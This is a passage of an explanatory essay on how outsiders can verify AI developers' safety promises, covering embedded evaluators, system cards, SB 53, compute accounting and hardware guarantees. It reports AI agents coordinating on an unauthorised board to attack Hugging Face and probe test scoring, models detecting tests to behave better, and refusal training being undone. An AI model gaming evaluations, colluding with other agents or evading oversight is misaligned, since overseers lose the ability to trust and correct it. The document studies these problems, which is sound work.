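The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. Amodei called six weeks substantial in such a close race, and said that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. But smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six weeks entirely would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks.

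Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but there is no sign that they thought it costly.

The staff transfers may be the most useful part of Anthropic's announcement. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. A careless firm would be reluctant to take its best engineers off the next product for long. The employees would know whether they had really changed jobs, and some will eventually leave and be free to talk about it.

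One act is rarely enough to show what kind of company a developer is. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* compares two lists of the company's actions. Chief executive Dario Amodei's list of costly choices includes delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. A critic, Nathan Calvin, lists the abandoned pause pledge, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. An outsider should compare both lists with what a careless firm in Anthropic's position would have done. For example, export limits that mainly hurt rivals deserve less weight than a lost contract.

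### Whether promises quiet the demand for rules

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often satisfy the public with symbols while organised interests get the material benefits. His main examples were American laws regulating business. A law would appear to bring monopolies or utilities under control, and the public would stop worrying, a response Edelman called quiescence. The companies would go on much as before because they were still paying attention to how officials enforced the law.

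Edelman was writing about laws, but his argument also fits voluntary promises. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. If Edelman is right, a safety pledge that fails every test in this section could still succeed politically by making legislation seem unnecessary.

AI companies give a different account. Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that these policies then informed the European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York. In a passage quoted by Fudan University, Amodei credits the company with helping pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a third law in Illinois. On this view, voluntary promises let companies test rules before legislators make them compulsory.

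The best direct test of Edelman's idea comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation when they learned that companies had adopted modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A joint accord between the leading AI companies might therefore reduce demand for regulation more than one company's policy would, though people may fear AI in ways they do not fear ordinary pollution.

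So far the public shows little sign of having gone quiet about AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, nearly two years after the White House pledges, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Edelman could still be right, because people can hold an opinion without acting on it. He would have looked at what legislators did. The 2023 pledges were supposed to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and in November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal law.

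California's experience partly supports the companies' account. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Several companies already had such frameworks, which made the requirement easier to draft and made it harder to argue that compliance was impossible. A year earlier, however, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed despite having signed both the White House and Seoul commitments.

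Voluntary promises may therefore have made laws like SB 53 more likely and stricter laws less likely. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down their own rules and obey them, which the leading developers had already said they would do. Once a published framework becomes enforceable, a company also has a reason to put less in it. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first developer to create a separate framework for legal compliance, which is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic says it uses separate documents so its voluntary policy can stay focused on the worst risks.

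Legislators can learn something about whether a company meant its promise by offering to turn it into law, with the same wording and a penalty for breaking it. A company that meant to keep the promise would lose some flexibility but would gain the assurance that its competitors had to keep it too. That should appeal to a developer that said it abandoned a pledge because others would not stop. A company that made the promise only to calm the public would have much more to lose.

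## Giving outsiders the means to check AI developers

Neither a law nor a company's reputation can do much to enforce a safety promise if nobody outside the company can see whether it is keeping the promise. Outsiders can check an AI developer in several ways:

| Check | What the outsider sees | Who usually pays | Who controls publication | What stays uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own system card | A summary of the developer's tests | The developer | The developer | Whether it left out bad results |
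| Outside test before release | A nearly finished model | The developer or the tester's donors | The tester, within a contract | What happened earlier inside the company |
| Evaluator inside the company | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Anything outside the agreed limits |
| Audit required by law | Whatever the law lets the auditor demand | Usually the audited company | Legislators, through the law's terms | Dangers that no known test can measure |
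| Measurement of computing hardware | How many chips there are and how busy they are | Governments, chipmakers or developers | Whoever runs the scheme | What the computing was for |

### Testing a finished model

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests the model took and the remaining risks. The developer chooses the tests and writes the report. If a model passed 27 tests and failed three, a card that mentioned only the 27 would look the same as the card for a model that took only 27 tests and passed them all.

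Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still happens inside the companies. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper criticising some common testing methods, arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Outside testers can look for faults that the developer missed. OpenAI has let them test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception and sabotage.

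A developer can limit what these testers tell the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

Tests just before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger may depend on how well the staff monitor it.

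A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, an unsafe model that does not detect the test passes 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely beforehand. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 90%. If the unsafe model detects the test 60% of the time and always passes when it does, it passes 64% of the time overall, and a pass raises the probability of safety to only about 60%.

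Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Even an honest, independent tester faces this problem.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

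METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. To read them all during their six days on site, the three investigators would each have had to read about 3,900 a day.

They instead gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

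Some findings are more reliable than others. Another investigator with the same logs could count the participating agents again, although the count would be only as complete as the logs OpenAI supplied. METR also concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. That conclusion depends on interpreting what the agents wrote, so mistakes by an AI reader could affect it more than they would affect the count.

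The investigators knew what to look for because the attack had a victim outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, which disclosed it several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. No outsider would have reported a problem confined to OpenAI's own systems, so finding one would probably require an evaluator already inside the company.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

METR had already taken a step in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

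In September 2026, Amodei and then Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

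Anthropic's scheme started first. The company announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

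According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the terms do not let Anthropic veto METR's reports, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR does not object to a redaction, that is some evidence that the redaction does not hide a serious danger, since METR would probably object if it did.

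Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that fears losing a large client has a reason to soften its findings, even if its contract lets it publish them.

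Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners get their powers from the law and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training, but it will also publish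 its findings.

The terms vary between evaluators:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access began by 15 October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, apart from some excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Pre-approved staff |
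| Main restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI may redact non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before starting work. It will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will report what OpenAI granted or refused. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

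Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

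Which employees an assessor interviews can matter as much as how many. If five of 100 engineers know about a problem, an assessor who interviews ten at random has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of them, as in the earlier missile-site example. If the company chooses the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. Assessors at OpenAI may ask to meet other employees, but those employees might hesitate. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

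Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state their safety claims first, so that evaluators can try to confirm or refute them and publish the result. For example, a company might claim that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems. An evaluator who found one unmonitored agent would disprove it. Without the claim, the company could describe the same discovery as a routine gap.

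### Audits and investigations backed by law

Unlike a company's invitation to auditors, a law can penalise the company for withholding documents from them and stop it from dismissing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It can meet the second requirement by reporting that none did. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this provision.

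Even a mandatory audit would need a standard to check against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI auditors could check whether a company had followed its published safety framework, but they have no agreed tests for deciding whether a highly capable model is safe. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

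Courts and regulators can also force a company to produce evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into several AI companies. Unlike an embedded evaluator, these investigators can demand internal messages and testimony under oath. But they usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and much of what they collect may stay confidential.

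### Measuring the chips

Evaluators can examine only the models they know about. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a record of what the chips were doing could expose a training run that a company had hidden. It could also help outsiders confirm a pause in training, which they could not do in 2026.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre logs how its chips are used over time, and a verifier checks the log. The centre then shows that the unverified chip time is too short for a prohibited training run.

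Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain. A prohibited run that needs a million chip-hours would not fit into one month's gap, but it would fit into four months' combined. If better algorithms halved the computing it needed, two months would be enough. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unaccounted chip-hours and revise the threshold as methods improve.

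The verifier must also distinguish training from ordinary use. It could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but it would need the company's code and data. Measuring the chips' electricity use would reveal less about the company's work, but Scher and Thiergart think training would probably be hard to identify this way if a government were trying to disguise it.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

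As with missiles, only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could watch a chip plant much as INF inspectors watched the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk.

The resemblance between AI and missiles is limited. A missile leaving a factory is plainly a weapon, but the same chip can be used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions. A government could spread one training run across many small sites. It could also copy a finished model onto ordinary storage devices, whereas it would have to build each additional missile.

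A model can also change after inspectors have tested it. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors would need to know that the model in use was the one they had tested, and that no other powerful model existed.

Inspection also puts sensitive information at risk. An inspector who can read a company's training code may learn how to build a competing model, and one who can access the weights may steal the model. Government data centres may also hold intelligence or military work. The transparency problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control is therefore acute for AI. The scanner at Votkinsk eased this problem for missiles by measuring little more than one feature.

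Researchers have proposed several ways to do something similar for AI. The estimates of readiness below come from Scher and Thiergart, who made them in November 2024:

| Mechanism | What it would help to establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have not left their data centre | Possible immediately, if governments allow access |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit | Needs better protection against tampering |
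| A verifier repeats part of the declared work | The data centre's log is honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | The chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Secure hardware for testing a model | The tested model is the real one, without exposing its weights | Basic versions likely soon, but perhaps not secure against a determined state |
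| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claim about models and development | Strong precedents |

The limit on data flow works because a large training run requires more communication between groups of chips than answering questions does. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the constant updates that chips exchange during a large training run.

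Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is awkward for rivals that distrust each other, because the methods that are ready now require the most access and those that would protect secrets better are mostly unfinished.

### Building hardware that rivals can trust

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious of these proposals. A security processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a case designed to detect tampering. The processor would disable the chip if someone interfered, and it could either report whether the chip had followed agreed rules or prevent the chip from breaking them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

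Even if the device worked, each government would have to believe that its rival had not hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could build its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Both processors would still need a protective case that both sides trusted.

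Inspectors would then have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, including detailed physical imaging. The chance of catching at least one compromised device depends on how many there are:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

A secret training run would need many compromised devices, so sampling would be a useful defence against it. But one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the system, and sampling would almost certainly miss that device.

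A government could also stockpile older chips made without the security processor and use them for prohibited work, so an international body would need to register those too. Aarne and Petrie think a basic oversight system could grow relatively quickly, but a very high degree of assurance would take longer.

### How the United States could demonstrate restraint

Inspection can help a rival learn what American AI systems can do now, but the rival may worry more about what the United States would do if AI made it overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the United States uses that power to threaten another country's survival. They doubt whether AI will make this possible, but think a government that feared being trampled might attack first.

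Their advice is less discouraging when that government is unsure whether the United States will gain such an advantage. Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that AI can provide one and, if it can, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first. If Beijing also sees a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China, the overall risk of being trampled is 10%. American restraint that halved the chance of trampling would reduce the overall risk to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war unattractive. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same restraint would leave the risk at 25%. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would not have to last for ever.

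A presidential promise would be weak evidence, because perhaps nobody at home or abroad would punish a president for breaking it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest changing American institutions. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force abroad and could narrow the exceptions that let them delay reporting covert operations. It would have to word the law carefully, because an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. One earlier bill would not have covered such an attack, since it applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

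Foreign governments could read such a law and see how Congress had voted, but they would find it harder to know whether presidents were obeying secret reporting rules. A new rule about AI weapons could also alarm them by suggesting that the United States was close to having them.

A refundable deposit would put more at stake. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. The arrangement could continue indefinitely because the United States would still benefit from the chips. A rival could also send someone to count them.

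The United States might try to recover the chips by force during an attack. It would then have to defeat its rival and reach the chips before the host destroyed them. If it had a 90% chance of defeating its rival and an independent 50% chance of reaching the chips in time, it would have a 45% chance of doing both. A deposit large enough to deter the United States might still be too large for Congress to accept.

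Patell and Guest also consider ways to remove the option of violating other countries' sovereignty. American developers could write respect for that sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Such a commitment would be easy to make, and even sincere developers cannot yet make a model reliably refuse forbidden requests. A model with no obvious military abilities might also contribute to research that someone else turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

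"Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. The nearest precedent is the locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, but those locks don't restrain the government that controls the codes. An even more drastic scheme would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States launched a first strike.

Patell and Guest describe these last schemes and the deposit as speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and are not sure it should. They also expect any single near-term measure to be inadequate, though several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain. They do not claim that restraint is the best way to avoid a war. The United States could also try to preserve a balance of power in AI, so that no country gained the advantage.

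### The US–China AI dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington said the next exchange would take place by November.

The dialogue is a statement of intent. Each government can confirm that the other attended a meeting, but not that the other is developing AI more carefully as a result. The incident channel gives them more to check. If China warned that one of its AI agents had escaped and might be attacking American networks, American security teams could look for the attack. If they found an attack that China had not reported, the US government could ask why.

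Neither the dialogue nor the channel lets either government see the other's chips or models. As a small, checkable step, each could declare the chips at one data centre and let the other's inspectors count them. The count would not reveal what the chips were doing, but it could be done with existing technology.
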